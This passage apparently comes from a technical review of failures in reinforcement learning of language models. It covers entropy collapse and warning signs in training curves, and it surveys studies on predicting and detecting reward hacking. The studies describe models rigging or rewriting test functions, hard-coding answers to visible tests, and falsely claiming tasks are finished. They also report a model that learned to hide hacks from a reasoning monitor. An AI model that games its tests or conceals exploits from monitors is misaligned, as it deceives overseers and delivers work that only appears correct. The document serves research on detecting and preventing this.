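Preserving variety is most plausibly a real cure when lost variety is itself the problem, because more varied responses leave GRPO with fewer groups in which every response earns the same reward and the reward provides no gradient. Scarce data makes the loss of variety worse. In *HEALing Entropy Collapse*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found much lower entropy when they trained on a few problems instead of 1,000, and adding general commonsense questions reduced the drop. A sufficiently strong KL penalty can also keep a rare exploit below its threshold permanently, since the optimum of the penalized objective does not change with further training.

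Weak controls, however, often delay collapse only briefly. A KL penalty delayed it by about 40 steps under majority-vote rewards, and the weak likelihood penalty delayed it by about 20 steps in the search agents. Entropy control does not correct a faulty reward, because a policy with varied wording can exploit the same error in many ways. When mismatched probabilities cause entropy to surge, lowering the entropy does not fix the mismatch.

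On balance, entropy control treats a cause of collapse when the reward is sound but the optimizer is destroying useful variety. If the reward is faulty, entropy and KL controls mostly delay the exploit or limit its size, and a limit strict enough to be safe may also prevent most of the learning. A test of either remedy should therefore run well past the point where the policy originally collapsed and report true quality.

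### A diagnostic table

The table shows the usual pattern for each cause. An asterisk marks a tentative entry, based on few experiments or on theory, and a dash means there is too little evidence to name a pattern. The other entries are well supported, although those for likelihood displacement apply only to search agents trained with GRPO.

| Cause | Proxy reward | True reward | Gradient norm | KL from the starting model | Entropy | Length |
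|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited error in a learned reward | rises | peaks, then falls | – | rises | may rise, then fall* | may shrink or grow |
| Sampler and trainer mismatch | falls, often after early gains | falls too | spikes, sometimes late | – | may surge* | – |
| Stale samples | falls* | falls* | grows* | – | – | – |
| Lazy likelihood displacement | rises, then crashes | rises, then crashes | steady, then surges | – | creeps up, then surges | flat |
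| Entropy collapse under an exact reward | rises, then stalls* | rises, then stalls* | shrinks* | rises* | falls toward zero | varies |
| Harmless narrowing | rises | rises | shrinks* | rises* | falls | may shrink |
| Accurate but incomplete reward | rises | measured part rises, omitted part may fall | – | rises* | – | varies* |

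## Warning signs in the training curves

Measuring true quality during training is slow. On multi-turn tasks, validation can take about 72 times as long as a training step, according to Verma's book for practitioners. So developers watch quantities the training program already logs, such as entropy and response length, and hope these change before quality does.

A useful alarm must go off before the damage occurs and must not go off during healthy learning. Its threshold must also work on runs that weren't used to choose it, and none of the studies below tests that properly.

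### What moves each signal

All the common signals respond to harmless changes as well as to failures.

| Signal | Failure that moves it | Harmless change that moves it too |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | falls as the policy narrows, may rise as a rare exploit spreads | falls as the policy learns the task |
| Spread of rewards within a group | vanishes when every response fails or uses the same exploit | vanishes when the policy masters the prompt |
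| KL from the starting model | rises as the policy moves toward an exploit | rises with any substantial learning |
| Gradient norm | spikes when sampler and trainer disagree | jumps when a batch contains a rare success |
| Mean length | shrinks to empty answers or grows through padding | shrinks as the policy drops needless steps, grows on harder problems |
| Truncation rate | rises when responses never end | rises with harder problems or a lower limit |
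| Repetition | rises when the policy loops | rises with tables, code or restated questions |
| Malformed output | rises as the policy forgets the format | rises when the parser or prompt template changes |

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that low entropy shows only that a model's text is predictable to the model itself, not that the text is correct.

The spread of rewards is just as ambiguous. With an exact check, a prompt that the policy solves 90 percent of the time has the same spread as one it solves 10 percent of the time, so telling them apart requires the mean reward. With a learned reward, even the mean may not help, because a judge may score empty answers as highly as correct ones.

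KL divergence can stay low when the policy learns an exploit that requires little change. The survey of reward hacking by Wang and colleagues gives the example of a sycophantic tone, which barely raises the overall KL. Suppose the starting model flatters the user in one response out of a hundred and the trained policy does so every time, with no other change. The KL divergence is ln 100, or 4.6 nats per response. Over a 500-token response, that averages 0.009 nats per token, which would be hard to see on a plot.

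A length alarm needs both an upper and a lower limit. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) describes a run that rewarded low token entropy on programming problems. Accuracy peaked at 15.8 percent at step 20 and ended at 8.3 percent, with responses of about 8,174 tokens. Adding a KL penalty did not prevent collapse, but it made the responses very short instead of very long. An entropy alarm would have been useless in these runs because the reward favored low entropy.

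Training can also fail when the rate of malformed output is low. Verma lists a failure in which the format score reaches its maximum while accuracy stays at zero, because the policy has learned to produce the required tags but puts nothing useful inside them.

### A practitioner's thresholds

Verma claims that most failed runs show warning signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly breaks. The book recommends watching entropy, the mean and spread of rewards, KL divergence, gradient norm and format errors. Its suggested starting thresholds for intervention include entropy staying below 0.10 for about ten steps and, separately, KL divergence passing about 0.5.

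This evidence comes from experience rather than a controlled test. The runs used program-checked rewards, and most settings had only one run. Estimating an error rate would also require counting the healthy runs that crossed the same thresholds.

The clearest entropy log comes from a search agent trained without entropy control. Its entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. If entropy fell steadily, it passed 0.10 at about step 186. Verma describes the result as stalled learning rather than a crash, so there is no point of collapse from which to measure how early the warning came.

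Other runs in the book show how the same rules can fail. In one group of experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, entropy fell to between 0.05 and 0.08. The best run was still improving on validation problems at low entropy, and Verma concludes that a stopping rule based on entropy alone would have stopped that run.

A length alarm would have given late warning in the search-agent run described earlier, where reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The reward combined points for good search behavior with points for correctness, so the agent could score higher by appearing careful than by answering correctly. Between steps 500 and 1,000, average accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8 to 19.9 percent while the training score stood at about 0.50. Length and truncation surged only around step 1,302, at least 300 steps after that loss of accuracy. Doubling the length limit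 did not prevent another collapse at step 1,416.

Verma's most specific early sign is the number of turns an agent takes. It spiked about 15 steps before the reward fell in a set of four failed runs, and Verma suggests an alarm at 1.5 times the usual number. The threshold comes from the same runs it is meant to explain, and at least one of them ended because it ran out of memory. Fifteen steps is also only half the general minimum warning claimed in the book.

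### Classifying transitions by two scores

*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) compares responses to the same prompt at successive checkpoints to see whether the proxy reward and an outside judge's score moved together. The policies were small, about the size of GPT-2. Training used several versions of PPO and DPO on conversation prompts, with a preference model as the reward. A Claude model and an OpenAI model each rated the responses for helpfulness from 1 to 10.

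The first judge determines the label. The "aggressive PPO" column covers training without a KL penalty.

| Proxy reward | Judge's score | Label | Aggressive PPO | All settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rises | rises | stable alignment | 26 | 100 |
| rises | falls | reward hacking | 37 | 127 |
| falls | falls | optimization collapse | 27 | 99 |
| falls | rises | proxy under-alignment | 30 | 122 |
| unchanged | unchanged | conservative stagnation | 10 | 748 |
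| only one of the two moves | | mixed | 126 | 724 |

A separate label, evaluator gaming, marks the 75 transitions in which the two judges moved in opposite directions.

In one case labelled as hacking, a reasonable answer about tax software turned into one that recommended invented products called UberTax and LyftTax. The proxy reward rose from −0.375 to −0.198, while the judges' scores fell from 6 and 7 to 2 and 4.

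Many other cases may be noise. Any fall in the judge's score counts, however small, and each judge rated each response only once. In aggressive PPO, both scores moved in 120 transitions. If they had moved at random and independently, each of the first four rows would have about 30 transitions. Chance could explain the actual counts of 26, 37, 27 and 30. The labels are therefore more convincing for large changes, such as the tax answer, than for the overall rate of 14.5 percent.

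### Predicting hacking when it is rare

Abahana then trained a classifier to predict which transitions would become reward hacking, using only measurements from before the transition. The inputs were the proxy reward, the judges' scores and their disagreement, the reward model's uncertainty, KL divergence, length, word diversity and repetition. The classifier reached a ROC-AUC of 0.821, so it ranked a randomly chosen hacking transition above a randomly chosen non-hacking one about 82 percent of the time.

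Hacking made up only 6.6 percent of the test cases, which is 66 in every 1,000 transitions. With a recall of 0.789, the classifier would catch about 52 of those and miss 14. Its precision was 0.167, so only one alarm in six was correct, and the 52 catches would come with about 260 false alarms.

The classifier wrongly flags 28 percent of the harmless transitions. If hacking were ten times rarer and nothing else changed, it would catch about 5 cases per 1,000 transitions and raise 276 false alarms. Abahana recommends using the classifier only to decide what to check more closely. At the original rate, checking the 312 flagged transitions would find nearly four fifths of the hacking with less than a third of the work of checking everything.

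A second classifier, a random forest, had almost the same ROC-AUC (0.813) but a recall of only 0.105. The number of failures an alarm catches therefore depends on its threshold as well as its ROC-AUC.

Part of the classifier's success may also come from regression to the mean. Its strongest predictor of hacking was a high previous score from the first judge, and a low previous proxy reward also counted toward it. Chance would produce this pattern, because a judge score that is high partly by luck tends to fall the next time, and a proxy reward that is low partly by luck tends to rise. Together, these changes meet the definition of hacking.

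In the fitted model, higher KL divergence, more repetition and greater reward-model uncertainty all lowered the predicted risk of future hacking. Abahana warns against reading these relationships as causal, because the inputs are correlated. Still, a simple alarm on high KL or high repetition relies on the opposite relationship.

The test is also weak evidence about new runs. It split transitions at random, so the training and test data shared the same 64 prompts and training runs. More than a quarter of the transitions came from DPO and supervised reference settings where no hacking occurred. Recognizing those settings would raise the ROC-AUC but would not help anyone monitoring a single PPO run.

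Abahana also tried using uncertainty as a remedy. Uncertainty-penalized PPO trains on

$$\hat R(x) = \frac{R(x) - \lambda\,u(x)}{T},$$

where $R$ is the preference model's score, $T$ is a fixed scale and $u$ is the standard deviation of four scores computed with parts of the scoring network randomly switched off. The share of hacking transitions fell from 14.5 percent to 11.3 percent with $\lambda$ at 0.1 and to 10.9 percent with $\lambda$ at 0.5. In counts, that is 37, 29 and 28 out of 256. The confidence intervals for both reductions include zero, so the experiment does not establish that the penalty works.

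### Failures confined to a few prompts

An average can improve while some prompts get much worse. If a judge's score falls by 3 points on 6 of 64 prompts and rises by half a point on the other 58, the average rises by 0.17 and the checkpoint looks better than the one before.

Abahana found that in 3 of 12 settings, some individual prompts met the definition of reward hacking but no change between checkpoint averages did. In one PPO run, both average scores rose between steps 200 and 500, yet 14 percent of the prompts met the definition. Noise in single ratings probably accounts for some of these cases, but even without noise, both averages can rise while individual prompts meet the definition.

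Averages in a training log can hide a failure that affects only a few prompts. If an exploit cuts responses from 1,000 tokens to 20 on 2 percent of prompts, mean length falls only to about 980, but the fraction of responses under 50 tokens might jump from zero to 2 percent. Plotting the extremes of each signal, or grouping prompts by type, makes such a failure easier to see.

Monitoring each prompt separately makes false alarms more likely. If each of 64 independent alarms goes off by chance in 5 percent of checks, at least one will go off in about 96 percent of checks. A practical compromise is to raise an alarm only when the same prompt looks suspicious at several checkpoints, but this delays detection.

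### A testbed built on Wordle

Signals such as KL divergence measure how far a policy has moved, and both hacking and real improvement can move it a long way. A 2026 forum post, *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, tries to separate the two in a small word-guessing game.

The player has six tries to find a hidden word. After each guess, green marks a letter in the right place and yellow marks a letter that belongs elsewhere in the word. The flawed proxy gave more reward for yellow than for green. The true score rewarded solving the game, with more reward for solving it sooner. A policy counted as reward hacking only if its proxy score was higher and its true score lower than those of the starting model, a version of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct trained on example games.

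GRPO failed to produce a reward-hacking policy in seven attempts across this proxy and two milder ones. When the proxy was averaged over the turns of a game, exploiting it scored only about 0.03 to 0.04 more than playing normally. Summing it over all turns raised the difference to about 1.2, and one policy then began to play longer games. Its games averaged 6.0 turns around the 80th training group but were back to 3.75 by the 100th. An alarm on the number of turns would have stopped this run, even though it recovered on its own. Removing the KL penalty in the next attempt did not produce a reward-hacking policy either.

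The author instead created hackers by supervised training on the moves of a scripted player that collected yellow letters. The alarm compared each candidate with a trusted policy, using 2,000 logged games in which the trusted policy made some random guesses. Each game's weight was the probability of its guesses under the candidate divided by their probability under the logging policy. The effective sample size of these weights, described earlier, shows how much of the log is relevant to the candidate. The author set the alarm threshold at 0.05.

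| Candidate | True score | Effective sample size | Unfamiliar guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small harmless change | about the same | 0.64 | 5% |
| GRPO run that briefly dragged out games | slightly lower | 0.48 | 2% |
| Clear improvement | higher | 0.03 | 1% |
| Degraded policy, proxy also lower | lower | 0.12 | 12% |
| Policy first certified as a hacker, then cleared | about the same | 0.00 | 12% |
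| Three hackers | lower | 0.00 | 15–16% |

The alarm flagged all three policies that hacked the reward, but it also flagged the clearly improved policy and the one cleared of hacking, and it missed the degraded one. This pattern is consistent with the alarm measuring distance rather than hacking.

The last column gives the share of guesses that the trusted policy would have made almost only at random. This share separates the hackers better, and the author proposes using it to decide which policies to test first. But the author noticed the pattern only after seeing the results, and the cleared policy made as many such guesses as the degraded one. The hackers had also learned from a script, so their guesses may reflect that script more than hacking in general.

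For a fairer test, the author compared one hacking policy with a harmless policy whose weights had nearly the same variance. Three of six statistics separated this pair perfectly. To count as specific to hacking, a statistic also had to track the gap between proxy and true score clearly more closely than it tracked distance, and none of the six did. The results come from one small model and one random seed for the alarm, but they are a useful counterexample to any rule that treats a large change as proof of hacking.

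### How much notice a fast collapse allows

A warning is useful only if it leaves time to act. In one of Verma's runs on software repair, entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in about 30 steps. Another run collapsed at steps 18 to 22 according to its log, although the book's list of failures describes it as stable for about 80 steps. If the log is right, that run collapsed too early for anyone to have had 30 steps of warning.

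Waiting for ten low-entropy steps is also too slow to catch some failures. The repetition collapse that Cheng and colleagues reported took about five updates, so it would have been over before the alarm went off. Waiting for fewer steps gives an earlier alarm but more false ones, because single batches are noisy.

Fast failures therefore call for automatic responses, such as pausing the run and returning to a saved checkpoint. This requires frequent checkpoints. In one of Verma's runs, a step that normally took about 735 seconds took 965 when it included a save. At that rate, saving every fifth step would lengthen training by about 6 percent, a small delay compared with losing the run.

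A checkpoint from just before the visible collapse may already be damaged. Verma's search agent had lost accuracy hundreds of steps before its responses grew, so rolling back 20 steps would have restored a policy already exploiting the reward. Slow signals can still help in such cases, since responses may shorten before accuracy falls, and in agents the mutual information between task and reasoning may drop well before the success rate does.

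### Instability and errors in the reward

Gradient spikes, truncation, repetition and malformed output are mainly signs of instability, and a program can measure them without assessing answer quality. The spread of rewards shows whether GRPO still has reward differences to learn from. Entropy, KL divergence and mean length show that the policy is changing, but the change may be an improvement. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds less consistent weight updates in a run with reward hacking than in one without it, which is also indirect evidence.

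Judging the reward requires a second measure of quality. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) divides the rate at which reward improves on held-out prompts by the rate at which it improves in training, so a ratio below one means that held-out progress is lagging. With groups of four responses, the ratio stayed below one throughout training for two chat models, which the paper treats as a sign of reward hacking.

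Ordinary overfitting also lowers the ratio of reward on new prompts to reward on training prompts. But if the same faulty judge scores both sets, an exploit that works on every prompt raises both rewards, and the ratio stays near one. The new prompts therefore need a different scorer.

That scorer also has to measure the right thing. Judged only by the share of games solved, one hacker in the Wordle testbed improved on the starting model, from 53.0 percent to 64.5 percent. But it took longer to solve them, and its true score fell from 0.245 to 0.207.

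Small samples can mislead in both directions. The cleared Wordle policy first appeared to lower the true score by 0.051, but two repetitions on a less noisy test gave changes of −0.002 and +0.002. Verma's search agent scored 66.7 percent on about 36 trivia questions, but two later evaluations on 500 questions gave 55.6 and 44.0 percent. With 36 questions, the standard error is about 8 percentage points, so a loss of 5 points could not be distinguished from noise.

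Even a good second measure can lose its value if training depends on it. Wang and colleagues warn that signals used as penalties or stopping rules come under optimization pressure. A team that keeps adjusting a run until its alarm stops triggering may select for failures that the alarm cannot detect. At least one measure of quality should therefore stay out of both the reward and the stopping rule.

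## Predicting reward hacking before it shows, and exploits without collapse

A policy can exploit a reward without any of the changes visible in training curves. On a coding task, it may write a fluent program of ordinary length that also tampers with the tests. Predicting this kind of hacking requires other evidence, such as logs of earlier runs, the model's answers to questions about the scorer, or its internal activations.

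### Exploits that barely move the curves

An exploit that changes little else adds little KL divergence, as with the flattering tone described earlier. If the share of programs with a rigged test function rises from one in a thousand to one half, the divergence over a 500-token program is less than 0.006 nats per token. A rigged function may take only two or three lines, so mean length hardly changes either. Entropy changes mainly at the few tokens where the policy starts to write the function.

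There is little direct evidence from runs that log both these signals and the hacking rate. In Abahana's small runs, described earlier, higher KL divergence was even associated with a lower predicted risk of hacking.

*Countdown-Code*, which uses an arithmetic puzzle with a test that models could rewrite, gives indirect evidence about variety in model outputs. Khalifa and colleagues compared two models that learned to cheat. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen cheating in its supervised training, always rewrote the test to accept everything. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, changed the puzzle's target number to match an expression it could write. Khalifa and colleagues describe the larger model as collapsed around one exploit and the smaller model's output as more spread out.

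Some of their evidence, however, suggests that the larger model had not fully collapsed onto one response. It cheated 96.3 percent of the time when it always chose the most likely token, but only 85.0 percent of the time when it sampled. A fully collapsed policy would behave almost the same in both cases. The smaller model's rate hardly changed. These tests compare finished models, so they don't show how entropy changed while the hacking spread.

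### Simulating a run before training

*SimHack* tries to predict reward hacking before a training run starts. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on two sets of LeetCode programming problems, each with a known loophole. In the first set, the prompt mentioned a test function without showing it, and a model could earn full reward by writing its own test function. In the second, the prompt showed a few example tests, and a model could hard-code the answers to them.

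They define the onset of hacking as

$$t_{50} = \min\{t : H_t \ge 0.5\},$$

where $H_t$ is the share of responses at step $t$ that hack. Onset therefore marks the step at which hacking becomes dominant, which may be long after it first appears.

In these experiments, a policy that hacked more often before training could take much longer to reach onset than one that hacked less. The same starting policy also reached onset at very different steps when the researchers changed the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of responses per problem. Repeated runs of one recipe differed too, partly because a rare exploit is discovered at random. The simulator therefore predicts a distribution of onset steps for a whole training recipe.

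It leaves out the network's weights. For each programming problem, it tracks only the probabilities of three outcomes (a correct solution, a hack, or anything else) and repeats this cycle:

1. Take the next problems in the recipe and draw outcomes for each from its current probabilities.
2. Compute advantages from the rewards for those outcomes, as GRPO does.
3. Adjust the log-odds of correct solutions and hacks on every problem, including problems outside the batch.

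Without a momentum term that smooths the steps, the adjustment is

$$\Delta_{t+1} = (1 + \eta A_t)\odot\Delta_t + \eta\, b_t.$$

Here $\Delta$ holds the changes in log-odds since training began, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\odot$ is entrywise multiplication. The term $A_t$ strengthens or weakens earlier changes, and $b_t$ adds new ones. Both depend on the outcomes in the batch, so a rewarded hack on one problem can make hacks on other problems more likely. The researchers fit the size of these effects to the logs of a few real training runs.

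Suppose attempts at a problem start with 20 percent correct solutions, 1 percent hacks and 79 percent other outcomes. Raising the log-odds of a hack by 4 increases hacks to 36 percent, and raising them by 5 instead increases hacks to 60 percent.

For the main test, the researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model under one recipe. They then predicted onset for the larger model under eight recipes, using samples taken from that model before training and no data from its training runs. For comparison, they predicted onset from five real runs of each target recipe.

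| | *SimHack* | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Loss for the 20th percentile of onset (lower is better) | 0.079 | 0.083 |

This is a true and accurate forecast, though the comparison makes it look somewhat better than it is. Five runs give a noisy estimate of a median, whereas the simulator can average over 100 simulated runs. Both methods also had zero error on a recipe with a low learning rate, probably because those runs never reached onset and the researchers recorded the final step instead. Without that recipe, the errors are 12.9 and 26.9 percent. The two methods were about equally good at predicting the 20th percentile, which matters most when deciding how long a run can safely continue.

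Only the recipes were new to the simulator, not the problems or the loophole. The simulator forecasts how a known exploit will spread if a detector can recognize that exploit, but it cannot predict an exploit that nobody has seen.

The simulator can also help choose a recipe. The researchers designed several problem orders by hand, picked four that did well in simulation and used them in real training runs. Onset came 96.6 percent later on average than with four standard orders, and accuracy before onset was slightly higher. They report no real runs of hand-designed orders that did badly in simulation, so it is unclear how much of the delay came from selecting orders with the simulator and how much from the designs.

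Reward hacking started earlier when easy problems came first than under many other orders. The researchers suggest that this order groups the hard problems late in training, when correct solutions are rare and compete less with hacks. Sampling more responses per problem also made hacking start earlier, as one would expect if a rare exploit turns up sooner with more samples.

In the problems with visible examples, ordinary mistakes that happened to pass the examples were fairly common at the start and hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding eventually dominated. The simulator also ranks problems by how strongly a hack on one encourages hacks on others. The response shown for the top-ranked problem returned memorized answers for three grid sizes and zero for all other grids.

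Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a broader framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. These measurements might explain why an exploit spreads faster under one training recipe than another.

### Asking the model what the scorer accepts

Reward hacking can also be predicted from the policy itself. Wang and colleagues argue in their survey of reward hacking that a policy can learn to treat its scorer as something separate from the task. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) tried to measure this ability, which they call PRIME, as it developed.

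Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct was trained with GRPO on programming problems. The reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test suite. A program could also fool this suite in three ways, for example by returning an object that counts as equal to anything. A complete suite measured true quality. A response counted as a hack if it scored at least 80 percent on the incomplete suite and under 10 percent on the complete one.

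At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of problems with finished solutions and asked about three things:

- **Correctness:** whether the solution solves the task.
- **Proxy recognition:** whether a limited test suite would accept it.
- **Exploit reasoning:** whether there is a specific way it could pass the tests while failing the task.

Two language models graded each answer from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of known hacks for which all three answers got at least 4. The graders rewarded clear and specific answers but had no test results, so a confident mistake about correctness could still get a 4.

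The abilities appeared in the order listed. They passed the same threshold at about steps 27, 47 and 103, whereas hacking did not reach a sustained rate of 25 percent until about step 164. About a third of the exploit reasoning found in the model's answers to the questions was missing from its own reasoning text, although part of this gap may exist because the questions ask about exploits directly.

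Beigi and colleagues tested whether the score predicts hacking by grouping 200 checkpoints from before sustained hacking began. The table gives the average hacking rate 20 steps later.

| Current hacking rate | Low PRIME score | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5–15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15–30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

Checkpoints with a high score but almost no visible hacking later hacked more than checkpoints with a low score that already hacked 15 to 30 percent of the time. Ranking them by current hacking rate alone would have reversed the order.

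The analysis controls for the current hacking rate but not for the training step. The score rises during training, so high-scoring checkpoints are probably later ones, which may explain part of the pattern. The questions were based on problems not used in training, but Beigi and colleagues did not hold out whole runs to test an alarm. They call their threshold of 0.35 descriptive. The score crossed it near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking. Success on the complete tests had already peaked near step 100, so an alarm at the threshold would have come too late to catch the best checkpoint.

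A high PRIME score shows that the model can describe an exploit, but the reward largely determines whether the policy uses it. At about step 180, the researchers continued training copies of the same policy with different rewards. When they switched to the complete tests, hacking fell from 40 to 3 percent while the PRIME score stayed near 0.73. When they restored the incomplete tests 80 steps later, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. In other copies, they blocked two of the three exploits, and the policy switched to the third. Its answers about that exploit changed 12 to 17 steps before its behavior did.

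### Removing the directions behind the answers

Beigi and colleagues also looked for these abilities in the model's activations, the numbers that its layers pass to one another. For each ability, they took the average activation before high-scoring answers and subtracted the average before low-scoring ones. The result is a direction $v$. Ablation removes the part of an activation $h$ that lies along it:

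$$h' = h - \alpha\,\frac{v^\top h}{\|v\|^2}\,v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength.

Ablating all three directions lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points, more than ablating random directions did. Coding accuracy without an evaluator fell only from 61 to 59 percent, whereas ablating a direction for coding success cut it to 44 percent. This is good evidence that the directions influence hacking. But the ablation also reduced partly correct solutions that passed the incomplete tests and increased plain failures, so the directions seem to affect how the model satisfies tests in general.

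The activations changed slightly before the answers did, at about steps 22, 43 and 96. However, the researchers computed the directions from the checkpoint at step 200, after sustained hacking had begun, so nobody could have used them as an early alarm in the same run. An alarm for a new run would need directions from an earlier run, and how well they transfer is a separate question.

### Detectors that use activations

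Wu and Tang (2026) reduced this difficulty in *From Rebound to Remedy* by taking a "shortcut" direction from the model before reinforcement learning. They recomputed the direction in models trained with and without access to an exploit. Its cosine similarity with the original was at least 0.99 both times, so the direction stayed valid during training. They then scored each response in a coding run and measured how well the scores separated hacks from other responses. This detects hacks that the policy has already produced, and a stable direction doesn't by itself give advance warning.

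Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, built a detector that assigns every token a probability of hacking. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary instructions or on examples of reward hacking, and trained a classifier to tell the two versions apart by their activations. They tested it on versions it had not seen, with 5 to 90 percent hacking examples in the fine-tuning data.

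Measured against GPT-4o's judgments of the finished answers, the detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 0.76 to 0.95 on these mixtures. The classifier learned to identify which version of a model produced an activation, so it may partly detect the style of the fine-tuning data. It can flag reward hacking before an answer is complete, but it does not predict how a policy will change during training.

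In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) later applied such a detector to agents in a text-based household game with added loopholes, such as choosing an easy grader or falsely claiming to have finished. They logged token entropy alongside the agents' exploits. They then predicted each agent's next action from its current activations and entropy, and tested the predictions on held-out episodes.

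For Qwen, flagging the fifth of steps that activations alone ranked as riskiest caught 68 percent of upcoming exploits. Exploits followed only about 2.5 percent of steps, so roughly one flag in twelve was correct. Adding entropy lowered the share caught to 61 percent but raised average precision from 0.134 to 0.156. Entropy helped more clearly with a broader class of bad actions, for which activations alone did no better than chance at this flagging rate.

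Strong hacking activations did not always lead to hacking. The Qwen version fine-tuned entirely on hacking examples had the highest activation scores, but the version with half as many hacking examples exploited the game far more, on 45 percent of steps. This study does forecast hacking, but only one action ahead and in a model whose weights are fixed.

Activation measures can also be computed from the scorer instead of the policy. Miao and colleagues (2024) introduced a preference model called InfoRM and a measure called the Cluster Separation Index, which rises when groups of the trained policy's responses lie far from the starting model's in the preference model's internal representation. Beigi and colleagues describe this approach as flagging overoptimization through deviations in the reward model. It detects a shift after it has happened. It suits exploits with unusual representations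 in the preference model, such as extreme padding, and could miss one represented much like an honest answer.

### Checking entropy before training

Entropy may be more useful before reinforcement learning than during it. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, asked whether entropy predicts which starting checkpoints will learn. They trained two coding models on example solutions for 1 to 5.8 passes over the data, then gave each checkpoint 400 steps of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and groups of eight.

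With Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, more supervised training before reinforcement learning raised single-attempt accuracy but lowered entropy, to as little as 0.12 nats. The checkpoint with the highest single-attempt accuracy was the worst starting point for reinforcement learning. As supervised training got longer, the best share of test problems solved within ten attempts after reinforcement learning fell from 80.6 to 48.1 percent.

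Silent groups explain why a failing run could not recover. By step 200, the run had a 2 percent chance of solving a problem in one attempt, which makes about 85 percent of groups silent. Entropy regularization during reinforcement learning did not close the gap to a healthy checkpoint.

Aphale and Liu recommend rejecting any checkpoint with entropy below 0.18 nats. This check needs no trial run, unlike the Model Collapse Step. Across 15 checkpoints, starting entropy had a rank correlation of +0.69 with the best later result. They conclude that entropy is a better guide than starting accuracy, but accuracy had a correlation of −0.75, so it is at least as good a guide if one knows that lower accuracy went with better results. The length of supervised training could explain both correlations.

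The rule is also sensitive to small changes in the threshold. The other model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, showed no reversal, but its lowest checkpoint entropy was about 0.185 nats, so a threshold of 0.19 would have rejected one of its checkpoints unnecessarily. The evidence covers only two models, so the rule needs a test on a third.

This check forecasts training that stalls, and it has no direct bearing on reward hacking.

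### When a warning sign becomes a training target

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports a case at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026).

In a small run that was not part of any production model, hacking-related terms became 61 percent less frequent during training, but solutions showed 26 percent more of the characteristics associated with hacking. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

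If the number of hacks also rose by 26 percent, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Hacks mentioned in the reasoning fell from about 89 to 80, while silent ones rose from 11 to 46. Anyone counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement even though hacking had increased.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scorer, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty changed what the model wrote, but it does not show that the penalty caused the extra hacking, which a flawed reward could produce on its own. More generally, adding a hacking monitor's verdict to the reward can teach a policy to hide its hacks from that monitor.

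The PRIME score would probably be vulnerable in the same way. It depends on clear answers to questions about exploits, so a penalty on high scores would reward vague answers, and the policy could keep using the exploit.

Choosing a recipe with a simulator is safer because the choice comes before training, so the policy can't learn to evade the simulator. The simulator's errors can still bias the choice. If a team simulates a thousand problem orders and picks the one with the latest predicted onset of hacking, that order probably ranks first partly because of simulator error. Training on the chosen orders, as *SimHack* did with four of its orders, shows how much of the predicted delay is real.
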